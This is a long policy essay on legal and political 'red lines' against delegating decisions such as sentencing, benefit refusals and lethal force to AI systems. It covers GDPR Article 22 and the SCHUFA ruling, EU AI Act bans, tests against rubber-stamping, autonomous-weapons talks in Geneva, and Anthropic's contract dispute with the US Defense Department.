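The best-known legal definition of a delegated decision is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.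 Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had to rule on what counts as a "decision". A German company called SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells them to banks and other clients. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she said was wrong. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

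The lender that made the decision about OQ didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated her score, and SCHUFA, which did know, denied having decided anything. The German court that heard her case feared that this left a gap in her legal protection.

The CJEU (2023) judgment closes the gap by applying three conditions. First, there must be a decision, and the court held that this concept is broad enough to include the result of calculating a score. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, as the score did, because no person at SCHUFA worked it out. Third, the decision must affect the person significantly. The score met this condition because the German court had found that a bank "draws strongly" on it and that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". In these circumstances, the score is itself the decision. The court wrote of "a risk of circumventing Article 22"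 if only the bank's act counted as a decision and the score counted only as preparation (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*).

The ruling also settled a disagreement among lawyers about whether a "right not to be subject" to something is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, concludes that the court confirmed it is a prohibition, and sees a prohibition with exceptions as a strength because it lets organisations use algorithms lawfully while holding them to transparency standards. The court called such scores "prohibited in principle" in its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), and left the German court to check whether German law contained a valid exception. Drafters who intend a prohibition should write "may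 not" rather than "right not to be subject".

SCHUFA is useful for wording a delegation red line because its test depends on what happens to the applicant, not on who signs the letter. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. In another case, someone would first have to establish how the decision-makers behave. Showing that their decisions almost always match the score would not be enough, because a careful loan officer would also agree with a very good score almost every time.

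An agency could separate the two by hiding the score from officials in a random sample of cases. Suppose officials refuse 98 percent of low-scoring applicants when they can see the score and 80 percent when they can't. The score is then changing the result for 18 in every 100 of these applicants, even if the officials believe they decide independently. If the figures were 98 and 97, the officials would be reaching nearly the same results without the score.

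None of this applies directly to prison, because the GDPR largely excludes the work of police and criminal courts on offences and penalties. A separate EU directive covers that work and has a similar rule against solely automated decisions, again unless the law authorises them. Some lawyers would in any case read the concept of a solely automated decision narrowly. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* places mere decision support outside Article 22, and gives calculating a probability of reoffending as an example. After SCHUFA, whether that example still falls outside presumably depends on how strongly judges draw on the probability.

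The drafters can choose from at least three wordings. "Solely" comes from Article 22, "a determining role" from SCHUFA, and "any part of the basis" from the French rule for courts.

| What happens in court | "Solely", read literally | "A determining role" | "Any part of the basis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software issues the sentence | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A judge signs every recommendation unread | Arguably allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
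| A judge reads the file, sees a risk score and usually agrees with it | Allowed | Depends on what she would have done without it | Forbidden |
| A judge uses software to find similar past cases | Allowed | Usually allowed | Allowed if the software doesn't assess the defendant |

The strictest wording is the easiest to apply, because it only requires checking whether a score is in the file. But it would also stop judges from using a prediction that might keep people out of jail. "Solely" is too weak for either sentencing or bail. An assembly could reasonably choose the strictest wording for sentencing and "a determining role" for bail, where the judge's main task is to predict what the defendant will do.

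Article 22 of the GDPR still has its original wording, though the EU is considering changes to the regulation. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and were waiting for the European Parliament to agree its own.

### The prohibitions in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the EU bans. Five of them relate to decisions about people. The table gives these five as they stand after the July 2026 amendments.

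| Banned practice | Words that narrow the ban | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | The score must cover behaviour or traits over time, and lead to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context | None listed |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Only if the prediction is "based solely on" profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime |
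| Inferring people's emotions | Only at work and in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality | Only these traits | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets; some police work |
| Live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, by police in public places | Only the "use" of it | If strictly necessary to find certain victims or missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes |

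The middle column shows how much a few words can weaken a red line. Suppose a welfare ministry scores claimants on their past dealings with it and investigates those with low scores. Because the ministry uses the scores in the same context the data came from, a claimant would have to show that the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate, which comes close to weighing advantages and disadvantages case by case. Similarly, the maker of a crime-prediction tool could add a few facts about past offences to its inputs and argue that the prediction no longer rests "solely" on a profile.

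The provision closest to a delegation red line is in a later paragraph of the article, on live identification. Police generally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. Regardless of authorisation, nobody may take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. The word "solely" appears here too, so an officer who looks at the match on a screen, looks at the man in front of him and makes the arrest has arguably complied.

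The amendments did not change these five bans. They added two bans unrelated to delegation, one on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act does not forbid a machine to pass a prison sentence. The legislators wrote in the recitals, the explanatory text at the front of the Act, that AI may support judges but that final decisions should remain with people. Recitals are not binding by themselves. The Act classes AI that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk, not prohibited.

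### Who is bound, and by which exceptions

Most of the bans in Article 5 cover selling a system, putting it into service and using it. The ban on live identification covers only use, so companies may still make and sell the technology. For prison sentences, a ban on use alone would bind the courts but let suppliers market sentencing software to them. A ban on selling any system that can propose a sentence would be absurd, because it would cover every capable chatbot.

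The 2026 additions solve this problem by setting separate tests for suppliers and users. A supplier breaks the rule on sexual images if the system is intended to make them, or if it foreseeably and repeatably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the rule only by using the system to make them. Drafters could likewise forbid suppliers to offer a system for deciding on imprisonment, and forbid courts to use any system for that purpose, whatever it was sold as. A judge who privately asks a chatbot how many years to give would then break the rule, but the chatbot's maker wouldn't.

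The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the assembly wants its rule to cover military courts or the detention of terrorism suspects, the drafters have to write that in. Participants in the London meeting expected governments and leading AI companies to cite national security and to claim that superficial human oversight was enough. The World Economic Forum article likewise leaves room for military applications in its rule against physical attacks on people. Whether to allow such applications is part of a longer dispute over human control of weapons.

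Consent is a poor exception to a ban on AI deciding who stays in prison. A prisoner who can have software decide her parole tomorrow or wait five months for a hearing will choose the software, mainly because the parole board is too understaffed to hear her sooner. An exception for delays would be worse, since it would reward a government for causing them. A court that cannot sit because of a flood or a cyberattack has a better claim to an exception, but it can release people or extend a deadline through a general order signed by a person, without having a machine judge anyone.

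Some uses of software in prisons don't need an exception to the red line. A program that searches the records for people held past their release date is useful, and the decision stays with an official if one checks each case the program finds.

### A person who only signs

The most likely way for such a rule to fail is that a person signs whatever the machine proposes. The Spanish data protection authority's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* quotes 2018 EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Mike finds the same principle, which lawyers call anti-rubber-stamping, in national case law.

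Rubber-stamping is easier to forbid than to prevent. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. People without the aid did better. Those who had it missed events that it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and instruments they knew to be valid. In the bail research described earlier, adding a recommendation also changed judges' decisions, even when the underlying prediction stayed the same.

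People do not always defer, though. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human. An official may therefore trust the machine too much for a year and too little after one embarrassing error, either way without judging the case in front of her. Deference is not always harmful either, since lenient recommendations apparently made some judges less afraid to release people.

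In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green used this kind of evidence to argue that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask of them. He argued that the policies then make matters worse, because they lend legitimacy to flawed systems and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility onto the officials responsible for oversight. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and let the public review and approve both.

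To illustrate his concern, suppose a system decides 10,000 cases, each with a right and a wrong answer, and gets 800 wrong. Officials review all 10,000 decisions and overturn 100.

| | System was right | System was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official accepts | 9,170 | 730 | 9,900 |
| Official overturns | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The officials caught 70 of the 800 errors, which is under 9 percent, and introduced 30 new ones. That leaves 760 cases wrong, so the error rate falls from 8.0 to 7.6 percent. If each review took five minutes, the officials spent about 833 hours removing a net 40 errors, or roughly 21 hours for each. They do have some skill, since 100 random reversals would have caught only about eight errors. The agency could truthfully report that a person had reviewed every case and that 70 percent of the reversals were correct.

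An agency that cared only about accuracy could use those hours better, for example by having officials spend 25 minutes on each of the 2,000 cases where the system is least certain. If these cases contained 500 of the errors, and the officials corrected half of them but wrongly changed 50 correct decisions, the error rate would fall to 6.0 percent. But this would break the red line, because no person would have decided the other 8,000 cases. A rule that only requires "human oversight" leaves unclear whether the review is meant to catch errors or to make someone answerable, and these aims call for different kinds of review.

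Green's criticism applies most strongly to people who check a machine's proposals, and much less to people who decide for themselves and look at the machine's output afterwards, if at all. This suggests that the rule should require people to decide before they see the output.

### Tests for an effective human decision

A decision is effectively human if the person making it has the information, time, authority and willingness to depart from the machine's proposal. The Spanish data protection authority's criteria already include whether the person has the authority to change the outcome, according to Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*. Helbing adds that the person must actually use the power to review the result on its merits.

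The costs below are illustrations for an agency that handles 10,000 cases a year and needs half an hour to read each one properly. Complicated cases would take far longer.

| Condition | Test | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The official has the whole file and can question the person concerned | About 833 hours, at five minutes a case to assemble the file |
| Time | The caseload leaves half an hour for each case | 5,000 hours |
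| Authority | The official can depart from the proposal without a manager's approval | Few staff hours, but less consistency between officials |
| Willingness | The official records a provisional decision, with reasons, before seeing the machine's | About 833 hours, at five minutes a case |
| Willingness | The official notices deliberate errors in planted cases | About 300 hours, for 200 planted cases at an hour and a half each |

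The total is about 7,000 hours, or a little over four full-time jobs at 1,600 hours each, compared with half a job for the five-minute glance in the worked example. That difference matters to an agency that hoped to save money by automating, so a legislature should settle the time required in the text and not leave it to the agency's budget. In courts, the tests mostly protect time that judges already spend, because a judge has normally held a hearing and read the file before sentencing someone.

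The provisional decision does the most good for the effort it takes. An official who has written "release, because she has a job and no earlier absences" has her own reasons to defend when the machine recommends jail. Her note also serves as the hidden-score test, because the agency can count how often officials change their minds after seeing the machine's proposal, and in which direction. If most changes follow the machine's proposal and turn out to be right, the agency has a reason to keep the machine as an adviser. If officials start writing the same six words in every file, they may have stopped judging each case for themselves.

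Planted cases measure attention directly. With 200 of them, an agency could estimate a catch rate of 60 percent to within about seven percentage points. The cases must look real but never affect a real person, so it is safer to use copies of closed files. Judges would probably object to planted cases in court, with some justification, because a ministry that tests judges can also pressure them. Exercises with past cases, run by the judges' own training body, would be a weaker but more acceptable substitute.

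Two simpler measures are worth avoiding. Logging how long a file stays open mostly rewards officials for leaving it open without reading it. A minimum reversal rate is worse, because officials can meet it by overturning decisions at random. A low reversal rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping either. Overturning 1 percent of cases is about right if the system gets 1 percent wrong, but alarming if it gets 8 percent wrong. The agency therefore first needs an independent estimate of the system's error rate, for example by having people decide a random sample of cases without ever seeing the system's output.

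### The sentence after redrafting

With these choices made, the assembly's eight words might become something like this:

> 1. No court, parole board or other public body, and nobody acting for one, may let a machine decide to imprison a person, decide to keep a person in prison or set how long a person stays there. This includes military courts.
> 2. A machine decides if it issues the decision or if its output plays a determining role in it. No sentence may be based even partly on an automated assessment of the person.
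> 3. Where the law allows officials to see a machine's assessment, they must first read the file and record a provisional decision with reasons.
> 4. Nobody may supply a system to make these decisions.
> 5. Software may do arithmetic on a sentence that a judge has set. Consent, urgency and lack of staff are not exceptions.
> 6. Each body must publish every year how often officials changed a provisional decision after seeing the machine's assessment, and how many errors they caught in test cases. A body that cannot show that its officials decide for themselves must stop showing them the assessments.

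The sixth clause puts the burden of proof where Green wants it. The phrase "a determining role" in the second clause is still somewhat vague, and courts would have to decide what it covers, though the figures that the sixth clause requires would give them some evidence to use.

The members voted for eight words, not these six clauses, so they should see the longer text before it goes to a legislature. The drafters could describe a dozen situations, such as the judge with the chatbot, the prisoner offered a faster hearing and the program that finds people held too long, and ask members which ones they meant to forbid. The drafters would then check whether the text forbids the same ones. They would learn little by asking members whether they like the text, because few people enjoy reading statutes.

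## Giving a red line legal and political force

The six clauses on imprisonment bind nobody until someone with power adopts them. A legislature is the obvious candidate, but governments can also sign a treaty, public bodies can refuse to buy certain software, and AI companies can restrict what customers do with their models or train the models to refuse.

### Rules that follow from a red line

Once the law reserves a decision to people, as with the red line "no machine may refuse a claim for benefits", many smaller rules follow from it.

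| Area | Duty that follows |
|---|---|
| Procurement | The agency may not buy software that issues refusals, and its contracts must let outsiders inspect how the software treats claims it does not approve |
| Design | The software cannot send a refusal until an official has entered reasons |
| Audit | An outside auditor samples refusals every year and traces each one to the official who made it |
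| Liability | A refusal that no official made is void, so the agency must pay the claim until someone decides it |

The liability rule probably matters most, because it moves the cost of a breach from the applicant to the agency. Suppose an auditor finds 10,000 machine refusals of a benefit worth £400 a month, and officials need two months to decide the claims properly. The agency has to pay £8 million in the meantime, some of it to people who were never eligible, so it has a strong reason to check its software before the auditor does. If the refusals stood until someone appealed, the agency would pay only the people who complained.

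A rule that weighs costs and benefits is a weaker basis for buying, designing and auditing a system than a red line. If a machine may refuse claims when it is "accurate enough", the buyer, the designer and the auditor each need an error rate, and the supplier can dispute all three. Under a red line, the auditor only has to establish who decided, though that is also hard, as the tests for an effective human decision showed.

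The smaller rules can also end up replacing the red line. An agency might log every refusal, pass every audit of its logs and still have officials who sign decisions without reading them. The statute should therefore state that following the smaller rules is no defence if a machine in fact made the decision.

### Comparing the routes

The speeds below are rough judgments.

| Route | Speed | Who has to comply | What happens after a breach |
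|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Usually a year or more | Everyone in the country, including public agencies | Courts can cancel the decision or impose penalties |
| Treaty | Several years, sometimes decades | States that join | Often only protest, unless inspectors can check |
| Public purchasing | Weeks or months | Suppliers to that buyer | The supplier loses the contract |
| Company policy | Days | The company's customers | The company can cut the customer off, if it finds out |
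| A model's written principles | Months, with the next round of training | Anyone using that model | The model refuses, if the training worked |

The quick routes are also the easiest to reverse. A minister could drop Britain's policy on AI and benefits at any time, while the French parliament's rule for courts has lasted almost fifty years. For benefits, a ministry could sensibly start with its purchasing rules, which would protect applicants within months, while parliament works on a statute.

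Treaties are slow, but some have worked. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, which run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. A country's promise that no program will make a certain decision is much harder to check than the size of a stockpile, because the country can change the program an hour after the inspectors leave.

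### Whether governments act on what assemblies ask

The best-known success comes from Ireland, where parliament set up an assembly of 99 residents in 2016, chaired by a judge, and gave it abortion as its first subject. The constitution had banned nearly all abortions since 1983, and politicians had mostly tried to avoid the issue. In April 2017, 64 percent of the members who voted wanted abortion to be lawful whatever the reason. A parliamentary committee then studied the assembly's recommendations, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 66.4 percent of voters chose to remove the ban.

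The assembly was only one cause of this. Campaigners had demanded repeal for years, and the government could not change the constitution without a referendum. But a later Irish assembly, on gender equality, led to two amendments, one on the family and one on care, that voters heavily rejected in March 2024. The government's wording on care was weaker than the assembly had recommended.

President Macron told the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate that he would put their proposals "without a filter" to parliament or a referendum, or enact them directly as regulations. They produced 149 proposals in June 2020. He immediately rejected three, and ministers and parliament altered or dropped many of the others.

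Estimates of how many proposals survived differ. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of sortition, puts the share implemented at over 60 percent. Reporterre, a French environmental news site, found in 2021 that the government had taken up only about 10 percent unaltered. That year, the members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

The proposal on short flights shows how both counts can be honest. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which left most of the routes they had in mind open. It counts as a law that responds to a proposal, but not as a proposal that passed as written. The stricter count is the right one for a red line. If an assembly votes to bar machines from refusing any claim, and parliament bars them only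 from refusing claims worth more than £5,000, the members have lost most of what they asked for, even though a minister could list their proposal as implemented.

Two differences between the countries matter for delegation. The Irish members answered a few questions on abortion that anyone could follow from the assembly to the ballot, while the 149 French proposals left the government much more room to choose what to adopt. The Irish public also made the final decision, in a referendum. A proposal for an Irish assembly on AI is now pending, but most red lines on delegation need only ordinary legislation, so no referendum would force the government to take a position. A commissioner would have to create that pressure another way, for example by promising a recorded vote in parliament on the members' exact text.

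### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so a ban on such weapons would draw a red line against delegating decisions to kill. Governments have discussed a ban for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons thought to cause unnecessary suffering or to hit civilians indiscriminately. The treaty's 128 parties held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Jurist reported that Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

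If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up 77 percent of its parties, enough to pass almost any decision under a two-thirds rule. But the convention works by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover such weapons. Israel also opposed the push, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Why have UN efforts to regulate ‘killer robots’ stalled?* (2026).

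Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text through the week.

| Time | What the draft told states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or perhaps only "consider and formulate", a protocol or perhaps an "instrument" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
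| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus |

Every change was a concession by the majority to keep Russia and the United States on board. By 2:00 on Saturday, it had already given up the commitment to a binding treaty, but Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the same conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

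A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it legally binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Swiss view is defensible, since the experts at least have a task and an end date, but the two main opponents can still veto the result.

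Løvold concludes that states serious about the issue will have to pursue it elsewhere. As precedents, the Global Call's organisers cite the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Coalitions of smaller states and campaigners produced both without the largest military powers. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind any of the armies that most want them, but it could stop members from buying or hosting them, and it would give everyone else a definition to argue from.

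More public support would not have changed the vote in Geneva, because the majority was already large. Public deliberation could do more to shape what the rules cover. The UN describes these weapons as systems that can select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without human intervention. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react does not normally kill anyone, so it may fall outside that description. A drone that attacks any tank in a marked area probably falls inside it, though some people would allow the drone if no civilians live there. The chair of the conference said that the process should separate the weapons that can be banned from those that states may permit and regulate. National assemblies could consider such cases while the experts are drafting, and a government that had convened one would bring its views on specific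 cases to Geneva, as well as a general statement about human dignity.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China agreed on one red line for delegating decisions to AI. At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government recorded this in one sentence of its account of the meeting, without signing a treaty, defining terms or arranging inspections.

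The limit was easy to accept because neither leader is likely to want a machine that can start a nuclear war without him. In Geneva, by contrast, states were discussing weapons that armies already use or are about to buy.

The sentence also leaves out the harder problem of a person who makes the decision but can't check the information behind it. Suppose a warning system reports an attack with 97 percent confidence and a president has ten minutes to respond. He and his advisers have no other source of information. He controls the decision roughly as much as the German lender controlled the decision about OQ's loan. Guterres seems to have had this problem in mind when he told the Security Council in November 2026 that building AI into nuclear command, control and communications was "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*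 (2026). He also repeated that only human beings may decide to use nuclear weapons.

The American survey ratings showed that hardly anyone disputes the principle, so an assembly would add little to it. Members could more usefully consider how much a warning system should be allowed to do, such as whether a leader must have a second assessment that no machine produced. Military secrecy would limit how much they could learn, but they could answer that question without knowing where the radars are.

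### The Global Call's deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, and to have the limits in operation by then with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes. In their plan for the last months before that deadline, the organisers hoped only that the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or that a group of willing states would launch them.

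With less than a month left, governments have no such agreement. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year" (Dominican Republic Post, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His target date is almost a year after the Global Call's, and he is asking for something weaker, because a framework for managing risks need not forbid anything. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's Call to Action urged investment in AI capacity in the Global South, though participants also wanted support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

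Several instruments do exist, and few of them reserve a decision to people.

| Instrument | Binding? | Does it keep a decision from machines? |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, 2021 | No | Yes, in general terms: life-and-death decisions, "as a rule" |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, opened in 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify it | No, it sets general duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
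| EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU | Barely, through the rule on live biometric identification |
| Company commitments at the Seoul summit, 2024 | No | No, companies set their own risk thresholds |
| US-Chinese statement, 2024 | No | Yes, the use of nuclear weapons |
| Geneva mandate, 2026 | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

The two clear entries in the last column are both non-binding. All 193 UNESCO members, including Russia, adopted the recommendation. Five years later, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". States seem willing to reserve decisions for people as long as the commitment can't be enforced.

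The campaign does not endorse particular red lines and leaves their definition to scientists and diplomats. Its workshops repeatedly identified the same six areas of risk, including cyberattacks, children's safety and help with weapons of mass destruction. Of these, only autonomous weapons and, to some extent, loss of control concern delegation. This focus suits the campaign's strategy, since a ban on helping terrorists is easier to agree on than a ban on AI denying people benefits. But the campaign could succeed completely without affecting most of the decisions delegated to AI. Public deliberation would be most useful for the decisions that the workshops did not raise.

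### Principles that the public wrote for a model

An AI company can adopt a limit without waiting for a government. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that the model uses to evaluate and correct its own answers. In the 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to find out what the public would put in such a list. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis.

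Anthropic reported that about half of the resulting ideas overlapped with its own constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. A research model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

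Ordinary people can write principles that a company can train a model on without making the model less capable. Tests of bias cannot show whether the model would hold to a prohibition when a user pushes against it. The participants also wrote short statements without studying the subject first.

Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a more formal process for the United States. A council including 100 people representative of the country, serving two-year terms, would spend three months learning about AI and then select three constitutions from a pool that draws on the leading AI companies. The long preparation is a clear improvement on a Polis vote. But the council would select constitutions, not draft them, so it could not add a rule leaving a certain decision to people if no company's constitution already had one.

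A written principle is poorly suited to enforcing a delegation red line, because the model often cannot detect whether it is making the decision. Suppose an official asks a model to draft a letter refusing a claim. The draft is harmless if she has already read the file and made up her mind, but if she will sign whatever the model writes, the model is making the decision. The request is the same either way. The model could prompt her to confirm that a person has decided, but an official in a hurry would type "yes". Such principles work better as a backstop for AI agents that can send the letter themselves, because an agent can at least detect when it is about to act.

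### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic also had limits in its contracts, and the US Defense Department, a large customer, refused to accept them. The two signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Only the first is a delegation red line, since the second limits what people do with the technology.

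In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. President Trump and Hegseth then told every federal agency to give up the company's products for good. They also designated it a supply chain risk, meaning a danger to national security, and forbade defense contractors to do business with it, even on non-military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these actions and describes the record for the government's justification as "slim."

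The department had relied on two separate legal powers, so the company sued in two courts. The judge in California found one designation unlawful in August, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree, but it had not yet decided (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive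 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The courts have been ruling on the government's reaction, not on whether a machine may decide to kill. At the hearing, one of the judges who later sided with the department worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. That worry is a reason to distrust a supplier, and also a reason not to let its model fire weapons unattended.

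The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief for the government, objects that a company should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations", and that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war. This is a serious objection, because another company could set limits that supporters of these two would dislike. An arms manufacturer that disapproved of a war, for example, could use the same clause to stop its country from fighting. But a company is normally free to decline to sell something, and the government could have bought from a competitor without punishing this one. According to the Global Call's organisers, more than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their firms to keep the same limits. This suggests that one company's policy achieves little if its competitors will take the contract.

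Public deliberation would help most with AFPI's objection, because if Congress enacted a limit that an assembly had recommended, neither the company nor the secretary would have set it. Such a law would also make the contract dispute largely unnecessary. The department asked for "any lawful use", so a statute forbidding machines to decide whom to kill would exclude that use from a contract with any supplier. Until such a statute passes, the clause allows the department any use that the legislature has not prohibited.

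### Could a global assembly reassure rivals?

A national statute applies only within that country's borders, and a government may fear that a limit at home will help its rivals. Landemore and Tang see this as a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best for each side only if the others cooperate too. They want a global citizens' assembly to help assure each side that the others are keeping to the limit.

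The argument is easier to test with numbers. Suppose a government values the outcomes as follows.

| | The rival keeps the limit | The rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the limit | 4 | 0 |
| It breaks the limit | 3 | 3 |

If the government thinks the rival will keep the limit with probability *p*, keeping it is worth 4*p* on average and breaking it is worth 3, so the government should keep the limit only if *p* is above 75 percent. Suppose *p* starts at 60 percent. Inspectors the government trusts might raise *p* to 80 percent, and the government would then keep the limit. An assembly's resolution that everyone ought to keep the limit might raise *p* only to 65 percent, which isn't enough.

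An assembly could also make it more embarrassing to break a limit that a credible cross-section of humanity has endorsed. If that lowers the value of breaking the limit from 3 to 2.5, the threshold falls to 62.5 percent, and a government at 65 percent now cooperates. So the assembly could tip a close case even though it inspects nothing. But the effect depends on voters and a free press, and a government that faces both may doubt that its rival feels any embarrassment.

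This argument assumes that the table is right. If breaking the limit while the rival keeps it is worth 5 instead of 3, the government does better by breaking it whatever the rival does, and assurances about the rival won't change its decision. The situation would then be a prisoner's dilemma, which Landemore and Tang deny it is. They can point to September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all said they favoured a slower pace. But *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown that month on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins", and someone who believes that has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In the five national polls that Hendrix collected, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The public and its government may have different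 payoffs. If so, national assemblies might do more than a global one, because they would show what a country's voters want after studying the question.

Landemore and Tang's case is also stronger for some limits than for others. Assembly members could not check for themselves whether a company or an army was complying, for the reasons Xiyue gives against using assemblies to diagnose technical faults. But they could choose the inspectors, set the threshold the inspectors apply and insist on a public report. That might work for a limit on the pace of AI development, because inspectors can work inside the companies and training a large model takes months. It would be much less useful for a ban on machines launching nuclear weapons, because nuclear powers are unlikely to show their command software to a panel of foreign citizens or to anyone they appoint.

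## Reviewing and changing a red line

Whoever adopts a red line also has to decide how people could later undo it. Suppose parliament has passed a rule that no machine may refuse a claim for benefits. If the next minister can drop the rule with an announcement, it will not restrain a ministry that wants to cross it. But if nobody can ever drop it, there will be no way to correct the mistake if officials turn out to be refusing thousands of people whom a machine would have paid.

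### Rules for changing the rule

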